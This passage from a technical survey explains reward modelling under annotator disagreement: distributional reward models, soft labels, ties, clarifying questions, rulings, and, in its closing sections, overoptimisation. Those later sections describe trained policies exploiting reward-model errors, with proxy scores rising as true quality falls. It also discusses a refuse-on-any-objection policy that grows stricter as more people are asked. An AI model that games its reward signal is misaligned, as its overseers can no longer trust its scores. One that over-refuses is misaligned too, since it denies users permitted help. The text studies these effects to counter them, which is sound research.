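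### Predicting a spread as well as a score

The last three models in the table are distributional reward models, which predict a range of opinions about a response instead of a single score. The main version from Zhang and colleagues predicts a mean and a variance.

1. For each response, the model outputs a mean μ and a variance σ². They describe a normal distribution of the scores that different annotators would give.
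2. For a pair, the difference between one annotator's two scores is then also normal, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B. The correlation ρ is there because an annotator who likes one response will probably like a similar one. During training, ρ is the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1.
3. Fixed cut-offs turn the difference into a vote. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference.
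4. The area under the curve between two cut-offs is the predicted share of annotators who will cast that vote. Training brings the predicted shares close to the actual ones by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions.
5. To rank pairs by how divisive they are, the developer computes |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), with λ tuned on 500 separate pairs. A low value means that the means are close together compared with the spreads.

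In two example pairs, both responses have equal means and ρ is 0. When each response has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 52% of annotators will call a tie and only 3% will have a significant preference. When each standard deviation is 2, it predicts 14% ties and 60% significant preferences, split evenly between the two responses. A Bradley–Terry model would give both pairs a margin of 0.

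Learning from graded votes seems to help a good deal. An earlier version, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023, learns only from which response won, and it was worse at both predicting the preferred response and detecting disagreement. The version with graded votes predicted the preferred response about as accurately as the Bradley–Terry models, so its extra output did not noticeably reduce accuracy.

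The best detector on HelpSteer2 predicts what share of annotators will give a response each score from 1 to 5, instead of using a normal curve. It classes a response as divisive if the shares for 1 and 5 are both high. Zhang and colleagues used it to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations, and read the 50 that it rated most divisive. For 21 of these prompts, some responses complied and others refused, and another 8 prompts were underspecified. They did not report how common such prompts are in the rest of the benchmark, so it is hard to say how much these counts are due to the detector.

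### What forced choices leave open

If annotators may only name a winner, their votes do not fix the variance. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, start from the formula that such a model uses for the probability that people prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by 3 leaves the probability unchanged. For example, a gap of 1 with a combined standard deviation of 1 and a gap of 3 with a combined standard deviation of 3 both give 84%, so collecting more votes cannot show which is correct.

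A common factor would not change the ranking of pairs from most to least divisive, so this alone would not ruin a detector. Evenly split pairs are a worse problem because the formula gives 50% whenever the means are equal, whatever the spreads are. The votes on the length pair therefore contain no information about its variance. That information would have to come from comparing the same responses with others, but in many datasets each response appears in only one pair. The cut-offs in the graded version help because they tie the scale to what annotators mean by "slightly" and "significantly".

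Fang and colleagues add what they call anchor labels. Each response gets two yes-or-no labels, one for whether its quality clears a low bar τ₁ and one for whether it clears a high bar τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of clearing the bars, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which the cumulative normal distribution reaches those probabilities. Then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁

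Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1. If 84% of people think a response clears the low bar and 16% think it clears the high one, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, which gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

In the experiments, however, the anchor labels came from an existing reward model or a language model acting as judge. One machine rating per response does not measure how much people differ, so it isn't clear that the learned variance reflects human disagreement. The published tests don't settle this, because they measured accuracy and calibration on preference benchmarks. For models trained on MultiPref, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 71.7% with Bradley–Terry to 82.1% with anchors from the Skywork reward model, though some of that gain may come from copying a stronger model. On the PPE-P benchmark,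 the version with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2%, slightly below Bradley–Terry's 59.3%.

Forced choices also hide the reason for a split. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous votes of this kind reveal only the average preference on a pair. An even split can come from random choices, lasting differences in taste, or people who see a tie but have to pick one.

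Two changes to the questionnaire separate these cases. Allowing annotators to call a tie or abstain shows how many have no preference. Asking the same person twice shows how stable the preferences are, because

(how often two different people disagree) − (how often one person gives two different answers) = τ/2

where τ is the variance between people's average votes, with a vote for A coded as +1 and a vote for B as −1. On the length pair, two different people disagree 50% of the time. If people who see it again a month later change their answer 10% of the time, τ is 0.8 out of a possible 1, and the split is almost entirely a lasting difference in taste. If they change their answer 50% of the time, τ is 0 and the votes are noise.

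Measuring τ for a single pair takes many votes. In their simulations, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 anonymous votes per pair, plus up to 64 repeated pairs of votes and 64 votes with an option to abstain. Estimating the average τ over many pairs takes far fewer votes per pair, because the same subtraction works on pooled rates. For a few hundred pairs that differ mainly in length, two annotators per pair and one repeat question would be enough for a rough estimate. The estimate is too high if people remember their first answers.

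### Two votes on the same pair

Votes from two people on the same pair can also show whether a prediction of 50% reflects disagreement between people or the model's failure to tell different pairs apart. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) explain this with X-rays in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*. A model gives each scan in a large group a 50% chance of needing a cast. Every scan may be ambiguous, so that doctors would split evenly on each one, or half the scans may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to distinguish them. One doctor's label per scan can't separate these cases, because half the labels are "cast" in both. With two doctors per scan, the ambiguous scans produce all four combinations of answers equally often, while on the clear scans the doctors always agree.

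The same test works for a reward model. Suppose it gives 1,000 pairs a 50% prediction, and the developer buys two votes on each. Both voters choose A on 340 pairs, both choose B on 340, and they disagree on 320. The variance of the true share that prefers A is then

P(both choose A) − P(A)² = 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09

The standard deviation is 0.3, so the true shares are far from 50% on many of these pairs. For example, people might split 80/20 on half of the pairs and 20/80 on the other half. If people were evenly split on every pair, the voters would have disagreed on about 500 of them.

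Two votes per pair show the variance of the shares but not their full distribution. The same counts would appear if 640 of the pairs were evenly split and people were unanimous on the other 360. The difference matters to a developer looking for contested pairs, because this case has 640 even splits and the 80/20 case has none. Four votes per pair would distinguish the two cases, because voters would split two against two on 15% of pairs in the 80/20 case and on 24% in the other. A few hundred pairs are enough to detect that gap. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that two labels are enough if the measure of uncertainty is 4p(1 − p), which they call Brier entropy. The entropy in bits used earlier needs more labels.

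Their simplest procedure needs no retraining. The developer groups inputs by the model's prediction, samples inputs from each group, collects k labels on each sampled input, and uses the observed mix of answers as the estimate for the whole group. For yes-or-no questions with two labels per input, their bound implies that about 1,000 inputs per group are enough to estimate the mix to within 0.1, in the distance they use, with 95% confidence. The drawback is that all inputs in a group get the same estimate, including the length pair and the transcript pair if both fall in the 50% group.

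Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a network to make the estimate separately for each input. It learns from inputs with two labels each and predicts the second label after seeing the first. They compare this to a student peeking at a neighbour's answer, which helps only a student who does not already know the material. If the model has the right probabilities for an input, one person's vote contains no further information about the next person's. If it has lumped together inputs with different splits, the first vote gives a clue about which kind of input this is. Their estimate of the variance due to ignorance is

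V = P(A) × (P(second vote is A, given that the first was A) − P(A))

In the example with 1,000 pairs, the first vote is for A half the time, and after a vote for A the next one is for A 68% of the time. That gives 0.5 × (0.68 − 0.5) = 0.09, the same as before. The developer can apply the trained model to a new pair without collecting any votes. The model computes its prediction twice, once as normal and once as if somebody had already chosen A.

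Johnson and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10H, which contains 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, each labelled by about 50 people. With so many labels per image, they could estimate the true split, and therefore the model's actual error, fairly well. For their best model, the estimated variance averaged 0.054 and the actual squared error 0.052. For an ensemble of eight networks, a common way to measure a model's ignorance, the estimate averaged 0.014 and the actual error 0.053. On a harder version of the task with scrambled images, the ensemble's estimate stayed at 0.014 while its actual error rose to 0.148. The new method's estimate rose to 0.153 and its actual error to 0.150.

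The ensemble result complicates the earlier example in which many reward models all give the length pair 50%, because networks with the same design and training data can all learn the same wrong average. Their agreement on 50% is therefore weak evidence that people are split, and collecting two votes on each of a sample of pairs is a good way to check.

These guarantees apply only to inputs from the same source as the doubly labelled ones. For a court transcript unlike anything in that sample, the model's estimate of how much a first vote would help is a guess. When Johnson and colleagues tried the method on generated text, a confidence measure that should never exceed 1 was occasionally around 10,000, usually because the text was malformed. A detector of contested pairs therefore needs a separate novelty score.

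### Disagreement among models

Models used as substitute annotators, to save the expense of collecting several human votes, can all agree on items that divide people. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) fine-tuned eight networks from three families on CIFAR-10 and on FER+, a set of face photographs, each labelled with an emotion by up to ten people. On 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H test images and 33.5% of the FER+ ones, all eight networks agreed while the annotators were split.

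The CIFAR-10H figure overstates disagreement because a single dissenter among 51 annotators counts as a split. If every annotator mislabelled 2% of images at random, 64% of the images would get at least one dissenting vote, which is also the share in the data. Most of the splits are slight, and a majority of the networks gave the wrong label on only 8 of the 5,044 images in question. People probably don't meaningfully disagree about many of these images.

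FER+ is the fairer test because people read faces differently. The networks disagreed with one another on 54% of the FER+ images on which annotators disagreed, and on 19% of the rest. Correlations between a single network's uncertainty and human disagreement ranged from 0.41 to 0.55, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H. So disagreement among models contains some information about disagreement among people, but it misses nearly half of the images on which people disagree. Filtering by confidence did not remove the problem, since human disagreement was still about 60% of its overall average on FER+ images where the networks' average confidence was above 0.95.

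Singh and Pakrashi blame the training labels. Each image had only one label, so the training data didn't show where people had disagreed. Reward models trained on majority verdicts have the same limitation.

Results for text are more encouraging. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The three of them and 13 language models classified the texts by the same written rules. The models disagreed with one another mostly on texts on which the humans also disagreed. Clearer rules increased agreement among the humans and between humans and models. Nakamura, Tan and Yean recommend using disagreement among models to choose which texts people should review.

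This probably carries over to some causes of divergence better than to others. Several models may well detect that a prompt has two readings, just as they detect an unclear coding rule. But there is no rule for how long an answer about basil should be, and models trained to match similar majority preferences could all rate the long one higher.

If a developer has individual annotators' votes, training on them directly works better than inferring disagreement from a set of models. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) describes a text classifier with two separate signals. Disagreement among five small prediction heads measures epistemic uncertainty, and another output is trained to predict how ambiguous annotators found the text. On CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews, the ambiguity output had a correlation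 of 0.785 with the share of annotators who answered "unknown". Using only the other signals reduced the correlation to 0.356. Adding more heads improved the measure of epistemic uncertainty but not the measure of ambiguity.

The benefit varies a lot between tasks. The best correlation was 0.463 on HateXplain, a set of posts labelled for toxicity, but only 0.198 on GoEmotions, which has 28 emotion labels. Both were higher than the correlations for any of the standard methods compared. Preferences between chatbot responses may be among the harder cases, since the best AUROC in the tests by Zhang and colleagues was 0.648.

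A high correlation with disagreement also does not mean the predicted split is right. If 20% of people prefer a response and the model predicts 80%, the variance p(1 − p) is 0.16 either way, but the model picks the wrong winner. For this reason, *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) scores the match between variances separately from the match between full distributions. A developer who only wants to flag contested pairs needs only the variance, but one who also wants to accept the automatic verdict on the other pairs needs the predicted winner to be right.

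## Choosing a response to a contested pair

A developer who knows that people are split on a pair can collect another vote, but can also train on the split, treat the pair as a tie or leave it out. If users want different things, the policy can ask each user what they want, or the developer can give the reward model information about those users. If people disagree about what the system should do, someone with authority over its rules can decide.

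### Using the votes already collected

A soft label is the share of annotators who preferred a response, used as the training target in place of the majority verdict. If 60% of annotators prefer the short answer about basil, the target is 0.6 and the best-fitting margin between the two scores is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. With the majority verdict, the target is 1, which no finite margin reaches, so training on this pair alone would push the scores apart indefinitely.

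Fang and colleagues found that soft labels gave smaller margins, but the effect on accuracy was mixed. Bradley–Terry models trained on MultiPref scored 4.2 points higher on RewardBench with majority labels than with soft labels, and 2.2 points lower on PPE-P. Soft labels had a clearer advantage in reinforcement learning. With majority labels, the policy soon began to exploit the reward model's errors and its responses got worse, although the quality scores came from another reward model, not from people.

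*ResponseRank* (2025) tested annotators' agreement scores as soft labels and reports that they can be difficult to use effectively. Soft labels based on a few votes are also noisy. If a pair divides the pool evenly, half of all four-person votes will split three to one, which gives a soft label of 75%. Evidence from similar pairs reduces this noise. Starting from the Beta(11,11) belief used earlier, a three-to-one vote moves the estimate only to 14/26, or 54%.

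Even an accurate soft label does not make the policy's responses follow the split. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. If a share p of people prefer one response to another, the ideal policy multiplies its original odds of writing that response by

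(p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

where β controls how closely the policy stays to its starting point. With β = 1, a 60/40 split multiplies the odds by 1.5. With β = 0.1, a value from one of Chen and colleagues' summarization runs, it multiplies them by about 58. A policy that used to write short and long answers equally often would then write the short one 98% of the time, and the 40% of people who like long answers would rarely see one. A policy trained against a Bradley–Terry reward model behaves in the same way.

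Treating the pair as a tie seems natural when the split is even. Chen and colleagues tested ties on machine translation. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence, took the best and worst as a clear pair, and took the two with the closest quality scores as a tie. Adding the ties to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better translation as the winner, made the results worse. Two variants of DPO that give ties their own probability could use the same pairs without that loss. One of them relies on a formula that the statistician Roger Davidson published in 1970:

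P(tie) = 2ν / (e^(m/2) + e^(−m/2) + 2ν)

Here m is the reward margin and ν sets how common ties are. With ν = 1, the probability of a tie is 50% at a margin of 0 and 30% at a margin of 3.

Chen and colleagues' ties are pairs of nearly equal quality, whereas most people who see the length pair may have a definite favourite. On an even split, a plain Bradley–Terry model treats a tie and a 50% soft label the same way, because both set the target at 0.5. But a tie label would wrongly teach a model that predicts ties as a separate outcome that people don't care about length. On a 70/30 pair, a tie label would also erase a real margin of 0.85.

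Developers often leave out contested pairs. Meta discarded pairs with similar responses before training its Llama 3 language models with DPO. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models, annotators first discussed their disagreements, which raised agreement from 63% to about 85%. The developers then discarded the items that remained unsettled.

In training, though, omitting contested pairs can discard useful evidence. The 400 evenly split length pairs in the earlier example kept the reward model's weight on length close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without them, only the vague prior would remain, and the standard deviation would be 1. The reward model could then favour long answers by accident, and the policy would learn to write them. Omission is safer in a benchmark, where Zhang and colleagues recommend it, because nobody trains on the items. It also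 makes sense for pairs whose votes look like mistakes.

### Finding out what the user wants

The best response to the length dispute is probably to use a soft label for the default and let users choose the length they prefer. Suppose, as before, that brevity is worth +2 to half of users and −2 to the other half. Any fixed length suits 50% of them, while an answer matched to each user's taste suits 88%. Information about a user's taste could come from a setting, earlier messages or membership of a group with known preferences.

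If the developer doesn't know who holds which preference, they can also train several reward functions. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) requires the share of functions that favour a response to match the share of annotators who do. If 60% of annotators prefer the short answer, six out of ten functions should favour it too. A separate policy is trained on each function, so users could in principle pick a policy. But the functions may not correspond to real points of view because, as in the earlier example of three ranked responses, very different populations can produce identical pairwise splits.

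People who disagree about which of two responses is better may still find both acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each response to a prompt as acceptable or not. Each of the 107 prompts had three responses and three raters. On 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by most raters, so picking a single winner would have discarded at least one of them.

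That figure is weaker evidence of shared views than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if every rating were an independent draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have two or more responses that a majority accepted. But the result shows that people readily accept more than one answer when the form allows it. If most people accept both basil answers, the developer has little reason to keep asking which is better.

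When a prompt is missing context, the policy may need to ask the user for it. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" when the table lists one for 2018 and another for 2019. Annotators who assume different years will prefer different answers, and collecting more votes won't reveal which year this user meant. If a needless question bothers users a fifth as much as a wrong answer, the policy should ask whenever its best guess has more than a 20% chance of being wrong.

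Models are not good by default at deciding when to ask a question. In the dialogues of *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model without special training asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. With one of the methods tested, a model asked in every ambiguous case and no others, so the skill seems learnable, at least in a narrow setting.

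A developer who wants the policy to ask clarifying questions must also make sure that the reward model doesn't penalise them. On underspecified prompts, Zhang and colleagues found that a language model judge gave clarifying questions an average of 6.94 out of 10, compared with 8.48 for answers that covered several readings. The 50 WildBench prompts that their detector rated most divisive included six underspecified ones on which a model asked for clarification, and the model that asked lost on five of them. Training against such a judge would train the policy to stop asking. The useful human label here comes from someone who knows what the user meant and can judge whether the question was necessary. If the reward model is missing context that is already in the conversation, the developer should supply it, as in the case of the beginner and the chef.

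### Votes and rulings

A vote is one person's preference on one pair, whereas a ruling is a decision about what the system should do for every similar pair. The difference matters most when people disagree about whether the system should comply with a request.

One MultiPref prompt asks what concepts to include in a video game whose objective is to overthrow the US government. One response refuses and the other helps. Suppose twenty annotators have split ten to ten. Another vote would provide about 0.03 bits of information and leave them almost evenly split. The developer still needs an answer, because the policy will either help or refuse when the next user asks something similar, so the pair deserves the attention of whoever sets the rules. If each training round produces 2,000 such pairs, one more vote on each costs $4,000 at $2 a vote, which would pay for several days of a policy specialist's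 time.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive labelling, which surveys people's beliefs, from prescriptive labelling, which applies one belief, set out in written guidelines. In the paper's experiment, three groups of 20 people labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
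| --- | --- | --- |
| Give a personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition had no visible benefit, so a ruling has to be detailed enough to decide actual cases. High agreement shows that people can apply the guidelines consistently, but the guidelines may still be wrong.

After a ruling, votes become useful again because annotators now judge whether the response follows the rule. If they disagree, either someone misapplied the rule or the rule is unclear, and the developer can fix both problems. The old votes were about a different question, so the developer should relabel those pairs or drop them. Anthropic notes that written specifications guide the people who give feedback in RLHF as well as the automated parts of training.

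Disagreement can show which rules need work. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following instructions and giving honest business advice. They checked five OpenAI models against the company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. All five failed to comply on 9.7% of the requests where their responses differed most and on 0.7% of those where they differed least. Many of the failures came from principles that contradict each other or can be read in more than one way. The three language models that checked compliance agreed with one another only about 70% of the time, partly because they interpreted the document differently. The requests were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't apply to ordinary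 use.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a process for turning preferences into rulings. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each prompt, and a model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers drafted changes to resolve them, and OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside.

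The reviewers considered risks that could not be seen in individual rankings, such as whether a permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. In a related exercise, participants rated possible features of a response from −10 to 10. A rule-setter can learn more about people's reasons from these ratings than from a vote. But the process dealt mainly with preferences that the participants shared. OpenAI says no single default will satisfy everyone on points where participants disagreed, and raises the possibility of several defaults. Rulings are also provisional. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as an evolving document with a process for changing its parts.

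A ruling is the wrong response if annotators disagree only because some misread the task. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, recommend better training and quality control for mistakes, clearer wording for ambiguous rules, and deliberation where values differ. To find the cause, they fit a small model to each annotator's labels. The model learns which of 483 listed concepts, such as mentions of ammunition, lead that annotator to call a text unsafe. Differences between the fitted models can show, for instance, that some annotators judged the user's request when they should have judged the response. Unclear wording and differing values are often hard to separate, since clarifying a rule can mean choosing whose values it follows.

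### Medical second opinions

In medicine, predicted disagreement can be the reason to ask another person. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, trained networks to find patients doctors would disagree about. The data were retinal photographs that doctors had graded from 1 to 5 for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable disease that can cause blindness. Patients with a grade of 3 or more need a specialist. On more than 20% of the images, some doctors gave a grade below 3 and others gave 3 or more.

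One way to predict disagreement is to train a classifier on the grades and measure the spread of its predictions. Raghu and colleagues instead trained networks on the disagreement itself, which had an AUROC of 0.781, compared with 0.766 for the best classifier. They attribute the advantage to information that doctors have and the network lacks, such as a patient's medical history. Suppose two patients have identical photographs but different histories, and every doctor gives one of them grade 1 and the other grade 3. A classifier given only the photograph predicts an even split, which implies that two doctors would disagree half the time. A network trained on observed disagreement predicts none, because doctors grading the same patient always agree. The same approach would keep a reward model from treating the beginner and the chef as a contested pair.

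A second test used images that many doctors, typically more than ten, had graded individually, and that also had a grade three doctors had agreed on after discussion. The networks' scores predicted where the majority of individual grades would differ from the agreed grade, with an AUROC of up to 0.81. The scores ranked cases by difficulty about as well as the grades of five doctors would. For one image, the individual grades varied widely, but the three doctors still agreed on grade 1.

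Doctors can disagree about a diagnosis even though the patient either has the disease or does not, so a split vote doesn't prove that a question has no answer. Discussion can bring out evidence that some of the doctors missed. But there is no such fact about how long an answer on basil should be. Raghu and colleagues used the agreed grade as a stand-in for the best possible diagnosis and did not measure whether second opinions improved patients' health.

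Another reason to escalate is that one kind of error can be worse than the other. The earlier calculation, in which an extra vote did not improve the verdict, counted both kinds equally. Suppose 60% of doctors would refer a certain sick patient. One doctor has a 40% chance of missing the disease, but if a referral from either of two doctors is enough, the chance of a miss falls to 16%. For a healthy patient whom 10% of doctors would refer, the same rule raises the chance of a needless referral from 10% to 19%. That increase is worth accepting when a miss can lead to blindness and a needless referral takes up an appointment.

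### When a contested pair is worth another person's time

The medical case is an exception to the claim that contested pairs waste labels, because the next person may know more than the pool. For preference pairs, this exception applies mainly to disputes about errors. If annotators are split on whether a proof is valid, the developer should ask a mathematician or have a few qualified people discuss it, and give them any context the first annotators lacked.

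Before paying more for experts, a developer should have several experts and several ordinary annotators judge the same pairs, and check that the two groups differ from each other by more than the members of each group differ among themselves. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared the judgments of two ordinary annotators and two screened experts on each MultiPref pair. When both groups were unanimous, they picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha attributes this to the choice of annotators, but chance could produce the same figure. If all four annotators came from a single pool that split 82/18 on every pair, and nobody called a tie, two unanimous groups would still pick opposite winners about 9% of the time. The two experts also disagreed with each other on 50.1% of all pairs.

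The claim also fails when a split comes from a consistent minority. If one person in ten always objects to a certain kind of joke, their anonymous votes look just like occasional mistakes. Collecting more anonymous votes is inefficient, since most four-person panels would include nobody from the minority. The developer should record who cast each vote, as Jha also recommends, and look for people who dissent repeatedly. Someone who errs at random a tenth of the time has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of dissenting on all of three given pairs. The developer should then ask members of the minority what they object to.

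A safety objection can matter even when most annotators reject it. Oesterling and colleagues point out that a single violation makes a response unsafe, however good the rest of it is. If one annotator in ten notices that a recipe for a cleaning product would release a toxic gas, the other nine votes are no evidence that the recipe is safe. An automatic judge can't be relied on to give such objections enough weight. In Zhang and colleagues' review of divisive WildBench prompts, the benchmark's judge preferred compliance whenever some responses complied and others refused.

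Zhang and colleagues mention one consistent policy, which is to refuse whenever anyone thinks complying is unsafe. This policy becomes stricter as the developer asks more people. If 5% of people would object to a harmless request, at least one person would object 19% of the time in a panel of four and 92% of the time in a panel of fifty. A milder option is to score each response by a low quantile of its predicted rewards. In Fang and colleagues' model, the 10% quantile is the mean minus 1.28 standard deviations, so two responses with a mean of 0 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 2 would score −0.64 and −2.56. Lower quantiles selected better responses in their tests, but this method penalizes disagreement about style as much as disagreement about safety.

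It is therefore better for an objection to trigger a review than to decide the verdict. A chemist can check whether the recipe releases gas, and if it does, the response is unsafe regardless of the vote. If the facts are clear and people still disagree about whether the system should help, whoever sets the rules should decide.

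## Why optimised policies produce outputs the reward model misjudges

Training pushes the policy toward whatever the reward model scores highest. A response can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training reinforces it either way. This makes errors on unfamiliar outputs more dangerous than wrong verdicts on contested pairs, which usually do a developer little harm and which training doesn't make more harmful.

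### How selection finds errors

Suppose a policy writes 100 equally good responses to a prompt. Of these, 95 resemble the reward model's training data, and its errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The other 5 are unfamiliar, and its errors on them have a standard deviation of 2.0 points. All the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero, so the reward model doesn't favour unfamiliar responses on average.

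The highest score among the familiar responses is about 0.5 points too high on average, and the highest among the unfamiliar ones is about 2.3 points too high. An unfamiliar response comes top about 92% of the time, and the winner's score is 2.4 points too high on average. The errors grow as the policy writes more responses, even if the unfamiliar share stays at 5%:

| Responses | Average error of the top familiar score | Average error of the top unfamiliar score |
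| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 6.1 |

Real responses also differ in quality. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1, the reward model scores the top familiar response out of 100 about 2.5 points above a typical response, and it is actually 2.4 points better. The top unfamiliar response scores 2.6 points above a typical one but is only 0.5 points better. An unfamiliar response now comes top about half the time, and it usually beats a much better one.

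By contrast, if 55% of people prefer the short answer about basil, the pair is contested, and the reward margin that best fits their votes is 0.2. A policy that always writes the long answer loses 0.2 points of reward, and its choice is 10 percentage points less likely to match a random person's preference. More optimisation can't increase that loss as long as the answers stay within the range of lengths that people have compared. The loss can be larger in disputes about safety or factual errors, because one side may be badly wrong.

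### Overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy is optimised against an imperfect reward model. Human votes at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels, then optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising, which they call overoptimisation. The gold model always labelled the same pair the same way, so disagreement among judges can't explain the fall.

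One of their two methods, best-of-n sampling, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula that fitted best was d(α − β log d).

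They distinguish two causes. The first is ordinary noise in the proxy. If the proxy score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, true quality still rises with the score, only more slowly, so this noise can't produce a fall. They attribute the fall in true quality mainly to the second cause, the policy leaving the region where the proxy learned its trends. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers past the length people want.

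Average true quality can fall as the reward model's score rises, even without a false trend, if the model's errors are larger on unfamiliar responses. In the example where true quality varies, responses that score 3 are on average 1.9 points better than a typical response, but those that score 5 are only 1.0 points better, because nearly all of them are unfamiliar and most of their score is error.

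Gao and colleagues also worked out what fresh labels should do. If a developer covers the same distance d in k rounds and trains a new reward model in each, the predicted gold score rises by

β d log k

This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. The gain comes entirely from the β term, which they associate with unfamiliar outputs. The loss from ordinary noise stays the same.

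In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated rounds, again with a gold model in place of people. Each of four rounds added comparisons of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. After one round, strong optimisation drove the gold score below zero. When they restarted the policy from its original state in each round, the gold score after four rounds stayed positive under equally strong optimisation. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

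They found that training the reward model on labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest, so labels on earlier outputs are still useful. They also found that a policy that had already overoptimised was hard to repair by continuing its training with a better reward model, which is another reason to label a new kind of output while it is still rare.

Buying more labels without targeting them brings slow progress. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat training as choosing among responses whose true rewards come from one normal distribution. They show that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

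√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence from the starting policy. Once K passes log M, moving the policy further brings no more gain and risks overoptimisation. Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model fitted the predicted dependence on M closely. Over that range, M grows 500-fold and √log M by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues assume that the developer picks which pairs to label without knowing their rewards, so targeted labelling could do better. In their model, a response that nobody has compared has an average expected reward, and an ideal selector gains nothing by choosing it. Real reward models extrapolate, and may give such a response the top score.

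Overoptimisation also occurs with newer types of reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the policy earned its reward by meeting written criteria for medical answers. Its true score on a different set of medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

However, a changing policy does not always make its reward unreliable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a language-model judge's estimated probability that an answer was correct as its reward. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy. But 100 steps is a short run, and the questions had definite answers. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues, concludes that many reward models, especially those that output only a score, still generalise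 unreliably to unfamiliar topics, difficulty levels and formats.

### Reweighting old labels

Fresh votes are expensive. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes reweighting the old labels to update the reward model as the policy changes, without collecting new votes.

If a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, training makes it most accurate on the kinds of responses that the starting policy produces. Even with unlimited comparisons of those responses, training finds the best fit for the starting policy. The best fit for the current policy is generally different, so the estimate is statistically inconsistent.

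The earlier reward model's score can only rise steadily or fall steadily with length, although everyone prefers 200 words to both 20 and 2,000. If the starting policy mostly writes between 20 and 200 words, the best fit is a score that rises with length. The policy then learns to write longer answers. Once most of them exceed 200 words, the best fit is a score that falls with length, but the reward model still scores longer answers higher.

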